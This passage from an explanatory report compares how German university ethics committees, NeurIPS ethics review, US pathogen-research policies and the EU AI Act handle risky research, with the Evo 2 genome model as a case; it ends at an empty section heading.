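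Several of the conditions concerned dangerous viruses and other pathogens. One KEF told researchers to bring risky results back to the committee before publishing them. Others recommended publishing less, or not creating variants that scientists hadn't already described. Sometimes a KEF recommended stricter laboratory precautions than the state authority required.

The two wholly negative opinions were about partners. In one, the KEF considered an energy project to be plainly a collaboration on arms. In the other, the Chinese partners were known to work with China's military. A KEF also partly discouraged a project on simulation software, with possible uses in fluid mechanics and semiconductor technology, because the team would have worked with a US and Chinese company that had close military ties. In this small sample, KEFs have been firmest about who would receive the research. No one in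 the survey described a KEF rejecting a project outright because of what strangers might do with a published result, which is the usual worry about an AI model.

The contact persons identified only two of the 30 projects as computer science. They gave no subject for fifteen others, possibly to keep them confidential, so the real number may be higher. These counts come from the 2024 report and stop at the end of 2023, when widespread public use of chatbots was still new. AI research has grown a great deal since. The DFG announced a newer progress report in its *Wissenschaftliche Selbstregulierung und Sicherheitsverantwortung* (2026).

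KEFs took between one week and three months to deal with an enquiry. This is probably tolerable for a long project with viruses, but an AI team could miss a conference deadline. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert acknowledge that researchers have to balance ethical care against the speed they need to compete with other scientists. KEF members have their own teaching and research to do, and universities rarely give them enough administrative help. KEFs can also lose expertise when a post changes hands, for example when a university gets a new vice-president for research.

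Most researchers may not know that their KEF exists. The contact persons rated its visibility within their institution below 50 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, and a quarter of them rated it below 30. These ratings were guesses and may well be too high, because people responsible for a service can overestimate how many colleagues have heard of it. Only half said their institution's website had information about the subject, and 14 of the 72 knew of any teaching that covered it.

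Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert conclude from the surveys that research of concern is a rare exception in universities. That may be true, especially under the strict definition, but the surveys can't establish it because they count only projects that someone brought to a KEF. A dangerous project whose leader had never heard of the KEF would not appear. At Stanford, where every applicant had to consider the question, misuse came up in most projects. Most of those projects would probably not meet the German definition, but around fifteen cases a year across all research fields in Germany still looks low.

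KEFs now also handle questions about foreign partners. Twelve contact persons said that their KEF had discussed international collaborations, mainly with Chinese partners, and export controls had come up in sixteen committees. Siegmund said that judging foreign partners was not originally part of the Joint Committee's job. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert doubt that KEFs can do it well, because it takes detailed knowledge of another country's politics and science, and suggest that KEFs pass many of these cases to specialists. A new National Platform for Research Security may eventually take over some of these questions, which could give KEFs more time to consider what a project might produce. The Wissenschaftsrat, the council that advises German governments on science, has taken on the platform's service office (Wissenschaftsrat 2026).

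### Should Germany have a law?

In May 2014, also in response to the bird flu experiments, the German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, called for legislation on biological research with a high potential for misuse. The law would have defined such research and created a national commission that scientists had to consult before starting it. The DFG and the Leopoldina published their own recommendations within weeks, and Germany followed their approach instead.

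Sabine Salloch, a medical ethicist, compared the two proposals in *The dual use of research ethics committees* (2018). According to the sociology of professions, her starting point, society lets groups such as doctors police themselves when their members share an ethical commitment beyond their own interests and effectively control one another's work. Salloch examined how far biomedical scientists and their ethics committees meet these conditions when the danger is misuse. She concluded that biosecurity reaches beyond the scientific community, so Germany should combine professional self-control with legal oversight.

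Her argument applies even to a very conscientious committee of professors, because it would still be deciding how much risk other people should bear, and those people have no say in who sits on it. The members may also hesitate to obstruct a colleague at their own university. In 2024, KEF members discussed whether joint committees like Bavaria's might have fewer conflicts of interest because they draw on several universities.

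Relying on professional self-control is probably harder to justify in AI than in biomedicine, because biomedical researchers have worked with ethics committees for decades, while many computer scientists have never applied to one.

Defenders of self-regulation appeal first to academic freedom. Article 5 of Germany's constitution protects research, and parliament can restrict it only to protect other constitutional interests, and only in proportion to the danger. This argument is strong against a vague ban but much weaker against legislating at all, because life and health are also constitutional interests. The DFG and the Leopoldina accept that the law can limit research to protect such interests. A duty to ask for advice would also restrict researchers far less than a ban.

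Their other argument is that scientists understand the work and can react faster than parliament. Siegmund and Fritsch (2024) similarly defend self-regulation as flexible and close to the subject. The KEFs that asked for stricter laboratory precautions than the responsible state authority did are good evidence for this. But those KEFs were adding to existing biological safety law. No comparable authority checks most AI research beforehand, so a KEF's review of an AI model may be the only check before publication.

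Siegmund's remark that little research meets the strict test could support arguments for or against a law. A handful of projects a year may not justify passing a law and setting up a national commission, but a law that applied to so few projects would leave almost all researchers unaffected.

A reasonable compromise would be to make consultation compulsory for research of concern but leave the advice non-binding. Germany already has parts of this. Jülich requires consultation, some funders ask for it, and the higher education laws of Brandenburg, Hesse, Lower Saxony and Schleswig-Holstein explicitly require the involvement of research ethics committees. Compulsory consultation would still miss teams that don't recognise their own work as dangerous. The DFG could reach more of them without a new law by asking every applicant with an AI project a short question about misuse, with a few examples.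 At present, it requires a written explanation only from applicants who have already identified a direct risk.

Consultation also can't stop a researcher who listens to the advice and goes ahead anyway. There appears to be no public record of what happened to the nine projects that KEFs wholly advised against. If nearly all of those teams dropped or changed their plans, advisory review works better than Zurich's experience suggests. If most went ahead, the Ethics Council's case for a law is stronger, although its proposal covered only the life sciences and would not have applied to most AI research.

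## NeurIPS: review at the point of publication

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the world's largest AI conferences. Submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Its ethics rules apply to thousands of researchers it doesn't employ. It can't dismiss them or cut off their grants, but they follow its rules because a NeurIPS paper is good for their careers. German researchers can choose not to consult a KEF, but everyone who submits to NeurIPS has to answer its questions about harm, whether they work at a university, at a company or on their own. The research is usually finished by the time they submit.

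### From impact statements to a code of ethics

In early 2020 NeurIPS began to require each paper to include a broader impact section on its possible consequences for society, good and bad. Researchers submitting very theoretical papers could write that the question did not apply. Reviewers could flag papers that raised ethical concerns. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a group of ethics advisers. NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data. The rejections seem stricter than the official policy at the time, since *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022) dates the power to reject a paper solely on ethical grounds to 2021.

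Prunkl and colleagues thought the statements could be useful because researchers know the limits of their own methods and may spot a problem long before a regulator does. But authors might write vague statements, treat ethics as a formality at the end, or convince themselves and their readers that they had covered every danger. Some referees were already complaining on social media about the quality of the statements.

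Prunkl and colleagues also drew on an earlier experiment in nanoscience. Owen and Goldberg studied researchers who had to list environmental, health and societal risks when they applied for a British grant. Very few applicants addressed environmental effects, and none addressed future effects on society. Most wrote about fairly minor risks such as laboratory safety, much as some of Stanford's early applicants wrote about their volunteers. In interviews, they said that they lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". Those who went further had involved specialists from other disciplines. This suggests that a compulsory paragraph achieves little unless researchers get help writing it.

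In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist that also covers reproducibility, transparency and research ethics. In its guidelines, NeurIPS (2021) asked authors, for instance, whether their data contained personal information or bias against protected groups. The conference also recruited its first large pool of ethics reviewers that year, and in April 2023 it adopted a code of ethics.

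### What happens to a paper in 2026

Suppose the professor submits her paper on the photograph model. Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors and reviewers, she must complete the checklist and consider possible harm to society, but she can discuss that harm anywhere in the paper. Answering "no" to a checklist question is usually not a reason for rejection, and the conference tells reviewers to reward authors who are open about possible harm.

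The code of ethics also requires authors who work with human participants to go through their institution's ethics process or, if it has none, to arrange an informal equivalent, such as a review by peers. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) explain in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* that the conference did not require IRB review because access to it varies so much between countries. Authors must also pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum wage.

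Unlike Germany's Joint Committee, NeurIPS rules out some kinds of work entirely. It does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it prohibits the circulation of work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity. In most of its code, NeurIPS only asks researchers to consider whether, for example, someone could use their technology to injure or discriminate against people.

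The technical reviewers then answer a question about ethics on their review form. They can report no concerns or only very minor ones, report a clear major concern, or ask for expert advice on a major concern in one or more of eight areas. A reviewer of the professor's paper might choose "human rights (including surveillance)". Area chairs, who each oversee the reviews of a group of papers, can also flag a submission.

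A reviewer who is sure of a serious problem is supposed to tell the area chair instead of asking for an ethics review. One example in the handbook is a paper that fails to discuss the dual-use implications of its method. The conference can ask for a revision, or reject the paper and encourage the authors to submit it to another conference. A reviewer could therefore raise the stalker problem without any ethics reviewer seeing the paper.

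Ethics reviewers volunteer through an online form. NeurIPS (2026) asked each volunteer to review up to five papers, mainly between 6 and 20 July, which overlaps with another large machine-learning conference. Ethics reviewers comment on risks and recommend mitigations, and the authors can reply. They can't reject a paper, but the program chairs, who run the whole review process, can do so in extreme cases, even if the science is good. When the chairs have rejected papers this way in the past, they gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

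NeurIPS can also investigate after publication. If it finds a violation of the code, it may withdraw the paper's published status, restrict the researchers' future participation and inform their institutions, which have powers over employees that the conference lacks. It does not routinely publish ethics reviews. Researchers whose papers are accepted decide whether to make their reviews public, so others can learn only from the cases they share.

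### How well flagging works

*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed account of the process. Later figures come from the conference's summaries (NeurIPS, 2023, 2024, 2025).

| Year | Submissions | Flagged for ethics review | Ethics reviewers | Published outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | No total; 13 went to advisers | Not given | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
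| 2021 (main track) | 9,122 | 265 (2.9%) | 105 | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on conditions |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 (4.4%) | 128 | Ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditions for 4 papers on datasets |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 (3.8%) | 396 | None |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 (5.5%) | 377 | None |
| 2025 | 21,575 | Not published | 641 | None |

The 2022 count is uncertain because Luccioni and her co-chairs reported 500 flagged papers at the time, but the next year's chairs gave a lower figure. NeurIPS does not appear to have published a count of flagged papers for 2025 or 2026, or any count of papers rejected or given conditions on ethical grounds since 2022, so it is hard to know whether ethics reviewers still influence decisions or mostly write advice.

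The 2023 chairs welcomed the fall in the share of flagged papers as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. A year later, the number of flagged papers nearly doubled and the share reached its highest published level. The flag rate depends heavily on how reviewers understand the form, which has changed several times, so the rise probably doesn't mean that researchers became much less ethical.

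In 2021 NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees each, as part of a wider test of how consistent its reviewing was. The first committees flagged 23 of these papers for ethics review and the second flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. This is more overlap than chance would produce, but a paper that one committee flagged still had only about a one-in-seven chance of a flag from the other. The professor's paper could easily get an ethics review or miss one depending on who read it.

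The ethics reviewers also disagreed with one another on about 26% of the papers that had two ethics reviews. Both found an issue in about 39% of these papers, and neither did in about 35%. Some disagreement is reasonable on hard questions, but it can leave authors unsure what the conference expects.

Many of the flags were mistakes. Some reviewers in 2021 flagged papers because they disliked how the authors had presented their results. In 2022, main-track reviewers flagged 419 papers, and the ethics chairs found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of them. Reviewers also missed papers they should have flagged. The chairs found some of these by searching for keywords such as "facial recognition" and for the names of datasets that their creators had withdrawn. NeurIPS has since fixed one fault by requiring reviewers to name an area of concern when they ask for an ethics review.

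Even so, some authors in 2021 said that the reviews had helped them and that they had made significant changes to their papers. Ethics reviewers mostly asked authors to discuss a problem, but they sometimes asked for new experiments, a different dataset or limits on who could obtain the code. All eight teams with conditional acceptances eventually had their papers accepted. But authors replied to only 140 of the 452 ethics reviews (31%).

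### The argument over timing

The main advantage of review at publication is its reach. A conference can ask about research that no IRB would see and no grant paid for, such as work a company did with its own staff and computers. It can do this across borders without waiting for governments to agree on a law. Authors want their papers accepted, so they have a reason to answer criticism they might ignore from a colleague. Reviewers also see the complete method and real results, while Stanford's panel has to guess from a proposal how a project will turn out.

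The chairs in 2022 also wrote that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus for their internal reviews. This may be partly true, but Microsoft's ethics programme dates from 2013, and Stanford's grew out of a rejected grant application.

NeurIPS can influence researchers only as long as they want its approval. In March 2026 the conference said it would bar submissions from organisations on a US sanctions list, including several Chinese technology companies. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that some senior researchers resigned in response and that the CCF, China's computing society, urged members to disengage unless NeurIPS changed the rule. The dispute was about sanctions, not research ethics, but if a country's researchers stop submitting papers, NeurIPS can no longer review their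 work.

The main objection to review at publication, raised by Bernstein and colleagues, is that it comes too late. Stanford put its review before the grant for this reason. By publication, a team may have spent a year on the project, and a student may need the paper to graduate, so it is much harder to ask them to start again with different data than to add a paragraph. NeurIPS rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds in 2021. The program and ethics chairs decided that the authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the final version was due. A reviewer who had raised the problem a year earlier might have saved the project.

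Late review also can't undo harm that happened during the research. In 2015 the committee of the networking conference SIGCOMM considered a study of internet censorship that had used thousands of people's browsers, without their knowledge or consent, to test access to websites. After long debates the committee published the paper with a statement about its ethical problems. The statement may have warned other researchers, but it didn't help the people whose browsers had already contacted the sites.

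Papers are often public before NeurIPS decides whether to accept them. The conference allows researchers to post preprints, early versions that anyone can read. Researchers can also choose to make rejected papers public on OpenReview, the conference's reviewing website. Rejection denies them the prestige of a NeurIPS publication, but it does not keep the work from people who want to misuse it.

The reviewers also have little time. Bengio and colleagues found that ethics reviewers often had to read a whole paper to judge whether its authors had dealt with a problem, which was a heavy burden. The technical reviewers who decide what to flag are under pressure too. Koniusz, Chen and colleagues acknowledge in *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025* (2025) that many authors have received late and low-quality reviews, and that quality is harder to maintain as the conference grows.

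These objections are good reasons not to rely on conference review alone, but weaker reasons to abolish it, because many AI projects get no earlier review. Knowing that reviewers will ask about harm may also lead a team to plan its next project differently, although the published figures can't show how often that happens.

### More scrutiny for riskier papers

In 2020 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit research organisation, held two workshops on publication with the Partnership on AI. The institute's resulting report, *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), recommends that reviewers consider the risks and benefits of every paper, and that papers they judge riskier face stricter requirements for publication. A paper on speeding up a sorting algorithm would face almost none. The professor might have to explain who could get her model, what she had done about private homes,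 and why publishing the details was worth the risk.

This is a sensible way to use reviewers' time, and NeurIPS already does a simple version of it by sending about one paper in twenty to a second review. The weak point is the first judgement, because if two committees rarely flag the same paper, much of the extra scrutiny will go to the wrong papers.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs conferences on language technology, has its ethics chairs sort flagged papers before any full ethics review, which should help. According to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), reviewers flagged 391 papers, and the chairs selected 75 for full review and recommended rejecting four. NeurIPS could combine this sorting with an early keyword search, which Bengio and colleagues also recommended. The search would catch some papers whose reviewers didn't think about ethics.

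The Montreal AI Ethics Institute also suggested keeping a record of papers that conferences reject because of their risk. Even an anonymous summary would give authors and reviewers some precedents, which they largely lack now. The institute also proposed that researchers publish the results they expect, including social and ethical effects, before starting a project, much as some psychologists register their hypotheses in advance. A conference could require this before accepting a submission, but AI researchers often change direction within weeks, and publishing their expectations would reveal their ideas to competitors. The requirement seems more practical for a few plainly risky areas than for all 21,575 submissions.

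### Openness and prudence

When a paper is judged risky, the next question is how much its authors should publish. Whittlestone and Ovadya start from a conflict in the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 set of principles for responsible AI. The declaration recommends restricting access when misuse is very likely and would endanger public health or safety, but it also calls for AI research to remain open to everyone. Openness lets other scientists check results and build on them, and it spreads the benefits beyond a few rich laboratories, but it also helps people who intend harm.

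Whittlestone and Ovadya suspect that most people on both sides care about both values and disagree mainly about facts. They separate three kinds of belief:

- **Risk.** Some people worry most about misuse, while others worry more that secrecy will concentrate power in a few companies and countries.
- **Efficacy.** Sceptics think that someone else will soon build and release whatever a careful team withholds. Others think that even a short delay is useful if it gives people time to prepare defences.
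- **Future needs.** If much more dangerous systems are coming, the field should practise restraint now, even if current models hardly require it.

For a particular paper, the question of efficacy often matters most. Someone who thinks stalkers could find a similar photograph model elsewhere will see little point in keeping this one private, unless they know that it is far more accurate than anything public. Reviewers can ask what a stalker would need, as a KEF would, but also whether he would know that the method exists and find it worth the trouble. Whittlestone and Ovadya recommend doing this with outside experts, and an expert on stalking would probably give better answers than another computer scientist.

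Later events have strengthened the case for prudence on the third belief. The discussion dates from 2019, when the dispute was over GPT-2, and much more capable systems arrived within a few years.

Whittlestone and Ovadya also point out that AI researchers were never completely open. Few laboratories always released working systems, and many papers left out details needed to repeat the work, often for commercial or practical reasons. So it is somewhat inconsistent to call withholding a model for safety a betrayal of science but accept it when a company does so for profit. But outsiders find it hard to tell the two motives apart. Whittlestone and Ovadya therefore want established processes for such decisions, like those in computer security, where organisations handle the disclosure of dangerous flaws, and in biology, where specialist bodies classify microorganisms by risk.

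A conference could provide part of such a process, since its reviewers don't work for the team that wants to withhold something. NeurIPS's code gives them only general guidance. Under the code, authors should release models with a high risk of misuse under safeguards, but they should also make accessible whatever outsiders need to examine the research, including a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. These provisions conflict for the photograph model, and the code has no rule for resolving this. One option would be to give the weights only to a few independent researchers.

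### What limited release can do

Limited release works best when the dangerous part isn't in the paper itself. The team that used drug-discovery software to find toxic molecules could warn other scientists without releasing the molecules. If the professor keeps the weights on her own server, journalists can send her pictures to analyse. She can refuse requests that seem to involve private homes, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts.

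The professor loses most of that control once she lets people download the weights. NeurIPS's example of a safeguard is requiring users to agree to a code of conduct before they get access, but a stalker can agree to the code and then ignore it. The agreement does give her grounds to complain if she discovers misuse, and it may deter a careless company. Removing dangerous material from the training data, as some developers of biological models have done, is a more durable safeguard, but she has to do it before training.

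Withholding the weights is also less useful when the paper explains the method well, because a skilled team could rebuild the model. Rebuilding takes less time as computing gets cheaper and coding tools improve. The delay can still help if someone uses it, for example to warn people that their holiday pictures reveal where they live.

When the danger lies in an idea that can be stated in a paragraph, authors cannot publish the paper and withhold the dangerous part. If the paper describes a new way to attack a computer system, the best option is usually to tell the system's owners and publish after they have had time to fix it. NeurIPS requires authors to follow the owners' disclosure procedures, but in 2021 its ethics reviewers found that some authors had written about attacks on public systems without adequately informing the organisations concerned.

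In the NeurIPS (2026) calendar, reviewing began on 29 May and authors learned the decisions on 24 September. If the professor had put her weights online in May, an ethics reviewer's advice in July to keep them private would come too late. The conference could ask anyone submitting high-risk work to withhold the weights, though not necessarily the preprint, until the review is over. This would delay the release by about four months, but the reviewers' advice could still affect whether the weights are released.

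## State rules: biological AI models in the United States and the research exemption in Europe

A government could make rules that every researcher in the country has to follow, whereas a conference can only reject papers and a university can only restrain its own staff. Neither the United States nor the European Union has really done this for risky AI research. American policy subjects certain kinds of dangerous biology to review or a ban, but does not cover the AI models that could help someone design an organism. The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI, exempts most research. A university team in either place can usually build a powerful biological model without government permission.

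### The 2024 policy and its lists

The bird flu experiments that started Germany's debate also led the American government to write a series of policies on dangerous pathogen research. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* traces these policies up to 2024 and points out ambiguities in them. The last policy it covers is the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), which merged three older ones and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

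It applied to federally funded research in two categories. Category 1 research had to meet three conditions:

- It used an agent or toxin on a list.
- Experts could reasonably expect one of nine results, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily or resists treatment.
- The institution or the funder judged that someone could misapply the findings, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat.

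Category 2 covered pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and experiments likely to make them more dangerous or to bring back an extinct one. A project that fitted both categories went into Category 2, which had the stricter review.

The lead researcher checked the work first, when writing the proposal and then throughout the project. If it seemed to fall into either category, she had to tell the funder and her institution's review committee, which needed at least five members. The committee confirmed the category, weighed the risks and benefits with her, and drafted a plan for reducing the risks. The experiments could not begin until the funding agency had approved the plan and decided that the benefits justified the risks. For Category 2, a panel in the agency's parent department also had to consider whether a safer method could answer the question equally well. If an unexpected result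 brought an ongoing project into either category, the researcher had to stop.

This review was binding because researchers who ignored it could lose their grant, and their institution could lose other life sciences funding. It still relied on researchers to report their own work, as Germany's committees do. But an American researcher could start by looking up her pathogen's name, which takes a minute, instead of having to imagine what a criminal might do with her results.

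The policy's binding requirements did not cover computational models, and funders would not check whether institutions followed its voluntary guidance on them. That guidance encouraged institutions to oversee computer-based research, whoever funded it, if it could produce models "directly enabling the design" of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a new agent or toxin. Institutions were to consider whether the research should go ahead and how to share its results and data.

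### From review to a ban

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). Universities had already prepared for the policy's requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In the order, Trump accused the previous administration of allowing "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful, with too little oversight. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), says the order ended federal funding for such research in countries like China and Iran. The order also suspended federally funded projects in the United States that might count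 as such research, and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy.

The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out in late July 2026, more than ten months after that deadline.

| | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Organisms covered | Listed agents and toxins, and pathogens that could cause a pandemic | Any biological agent |
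| Results of concern | Nine for Category 1, four for Category 2 | Seven, if they could also have "significant negative societal consequences" |
| Researcher | Checks the project against the lists and reports a match | States in writing whether the project meets the definitions |
| Institution | A committee weighs risks and benefits and drafts a plan | The same, and a designated official certifies applications |
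| Funder | Allows the work if the benefits justify the risks | Refuses dangerous work and sends possible cases to one national review body |
| Penalty | Loss of funding | Loss of funding and up to five years without new federal life sciences money |
| Computational models | Voluntary oversight by the institution | Not prohibited, but a federal group will monitor the field |

The biggest change is that the government will no longer fund research that fits the definition. In 2024, such research needed a good justification and a plan. The national review body now mainly decides whether a possible case is dangerous gain-of-function research, and the researcher's plan has to show how she will avoid doing any.

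The new policy also addresses a weakness of self-reporting that Germany has not addressed, which is that researchers can honestly fail to think of a danger. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say their work is not of concern, and an audit might alert them to a danger they missed.

Scientists disagree about the rest. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). One of them, the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thinks the policy could turn out too loose or too strict in practice, according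 to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

He has a point, because a footnote to the ban's definition calls for weighing the possible contribution to vaccines and other medical defences against the possible harm to society. A vaccine researcher therefore can't tell whether the ban covers her experiment until someone has done the weighing, and her university may weigh it differently from the national body.

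The policy is still being put into practice, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees. The projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold until the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issues its own requirements, according to the agency's notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

### Where AI models stand

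A team that plans to make or modify an organism must follow the 2026 policy even if a computer produced the design. But the policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless the research involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The government also no longer encourages voluntary review of such models, as it did in 2024. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House science office will instead convene a group from several agencies to follow developments where AI and biology meet.

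The ban covers a genome model only if the team builds it with a laboratory in a listed country. Germany's committees have also been firmest about who receives the research. But the ban achieves little if the American team then puts the model online for anyone to download.

Other recent rules also apply only once research reaches the laboratory. A draft biosafety policy from NIH (2026) would cover a wider range of biological hazards than the current guidelines, but only for research "in laboratory settings". On 5 November 2026 the White House released a policy on synthetic DNA, which companies make to order. Scientists with federal life sciences funding will have to buy it from certified suppliers that check the customer and the sequence. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that the duties fall on suppliers and customers, not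 necessarily on the people who develop biological design tools.

There is a decent argument for screening DNA orders. A design on a computer can't infect anyone, and many AI-generated designs would not work. Screening catches a dangerous design whichever model produced it, without restricting computer scientists. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among the signatories of a 2026 open letter asking Congress to make such screening compulsory.

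Screening DNA orders can replace review of AI models only if the screening is reliable. Buyers without federal funding do not have to use a certified supplier. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative urges Congress to close this gap. The US standards agency has also warned that AI could design dangerous sequences that current screening tools don't recognise. A model that did so would weaken the safeguard that is supposed to make reviewing it unnecessary.

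### The Evo models

Evo 2 is a good test of these rules because it is powerful, openly available and partly a university project. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, developed it with the chip company Nvidia and researchers at Stanford and two campuses of the University of California. The model learns patterns in DNA much as a language model learns patterns in text, and it can predict what a mutation does and propose new sequences. According to the Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, Evo 2 learned from more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, from over 128,000 genomes and other samples.

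Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants, out of its training data. ScienceBlog reports that when they tested the model on such viruses, it did badly, and on some tasks no better than chance. They also deliberately tried to get it to produce harmful viral material.

These were the developers' own checks. Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a professor at Stanford, and her group advised on responsible development and release, but no federal rule required a review by anyone with the power to reject the project. Nature's reviewers could not have done much about the release either. The Arc Institute announced Evo 2 in February 2025, and the model had been public for more than a year when Nature published *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* in March 2026.

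The developers released nearly everything, including the model's weights, code and training data. Other scientists can therefore check and improve the model, and a small laboratory can use it without paying a company. But the developers also gave up control of the model, so the safety of the release depends heavily on what they left out.

Leaving out training data is an attractive safeguard because it doesn't rely on users behaving well, and it has shown promise in language models. For biological models, though, Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* found that it is not sufficient by itself. The developers' tests can show that Evo 2 is weak in this area as released, but not that it will stay weak once other people have the model. The exclusion also makes the model less useful to people who study human viruses in order to treat them.

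None of this shows that Evo 2 is dangerous. Someone with bad intentions would still need a laboratory, materials and a good deal of skill. But AI-generated designs are getting harder to dismiss as theoretical. Scientists have used Evo models to design viruses that attack bacteria, and sixteen of the designs they made and tested, about 5.6%, worked. Doctors hope to use such viruses against infections.

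The 2026 definitions are broad. A "biological agent" includes any microorganism that can harm a living organism, so it could include a virus that kills only bacteria, such as the one in that experiment. A federally funded team would have to explain why its helpful virus is not dangerous gain-of-function research, though it could probably do so easily because serious harm to society is unlikely. The team that built and released the model that made the design possible would have much less to explain.

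### Europe's exemption for research

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes almost the opposite approach. It regulates AI in general, with the strictest duties for certain uses, but exempts most research in two ways.

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any system or model before it reaches the market or goes into use. A company can rely on Article 2(8) while it develops a product, but has to comply with the Act once it sells it. The Act's preamble gives freedom of science as a reason for these exclusions, and adds that researchers should still follow recognised ethical standards and other EU law, such as the rules on personal data.

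Suppose the professor with the photograph model works in Vienna. She can train the model and test it in her laboratory without thinking much about the AI Act. If she later licenses it to an insurance company, the exclusion for development no longer applies. A free public release is harder to classify because, although she may have built the model for science, it is hard to argue that research is its only purpose once anyone can download it.

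The exclusion for development also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Suppose a university hospital wants to try software that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first, which the Act treats as a high-risk use. Under Article 60, the developers must send a plan to a national authority and get its approval, though in many cases the plan counts as approved if the authority does not respond within thirty days. The test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. Patients normally have to give informed consent and can withdraw at any time, and the developers must be able to reverse or ignore the software's recommendations. They must also get any ethics review the law requires.

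Of the two exclusions, only Article 2(8) has an exception for real-world testing. A team that built its system purely for science could therefore argue that Article 2(6) keeps the system outside the Act even when the team tests it on the public. The preamble suggests that lawmakers wanted the testing rules to apply anyway, but Article 2(6) does not contain that limit.

The Act generally requires developers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. If an EU university repeated the Zurich experiment, its researchers would argue that their bots were exempt because they existed only for research. If that argument succeeded, the forum's users would again depend for protection on an ethics committee, whose powers vary by country.

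In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. It wanted to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028, and to allow real-world testing of more kinds of products. The proposal left both research exclusions unchanged. A team planning a trial should check which version of the testing rules now applies.

For a model like Evo 2, the research exclusions probably matter less than they seem to, because removing them might not give its developers any new duties under the Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and border control, but not the design of DNA. The Act also has duties for general-purpose models, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest two signs of such a model: its training took more than 10²³ calculations, and it can produce language, or images or video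 from text. Evo 2's training easily exceeded that threshold, but the model produces genetic sequences rather than language, images or video.

### Ethics appraisal in EU funding

European researchers face more questions when they apply for EU money. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, has experts screen proposals for ethical issues, as Horizon 2020 did. The self-assessment every applicant completes now has a section on AI and also asks about possible misuse of the results.

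The requirements that experts set in the appraisal become part of the grant agreement, and the Commission can check compliance during the project. Under the programme's rules, the Commission must reject or end a project that is ethically unacceptable. The programme also excludes a few kinds of research outright. For instance, it funds only civil applications and will not fund research aimed at cloning people.

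If a European team proposed a genome model, the experts could review the proposal before training began, even if the project had no human participants. They could ask which data the team planned to leave out, who would test the model, and whether the team would release the weights. They could also make an outside safety test a condition of the grant. The US federal government did not require such a test for the release of Evo 2.

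But the appraisal covers only projects that apply for EU money, and national governments provide most of Europe's public research funding. In Germany the same team might deal only with an advisory committee, in line with the country's preference for self-governance. A company paying for its own research would face neither. The grant agreement is also of limited use after the project ends, though a model may stay online for years. And Horizon Europe encourages open science, so the team may get advice from one part of the programme to share its results and from another to be careful with them.

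The appraisal therefore deals with risky research better than the AI Act, which is hardly designed for that purpose, but the appraisal still leaves large gaps. The simplest improvement would be for national funders to ask the same questions about AI and misuse, which would not require amending the Act.

### What lists catch and what they miss

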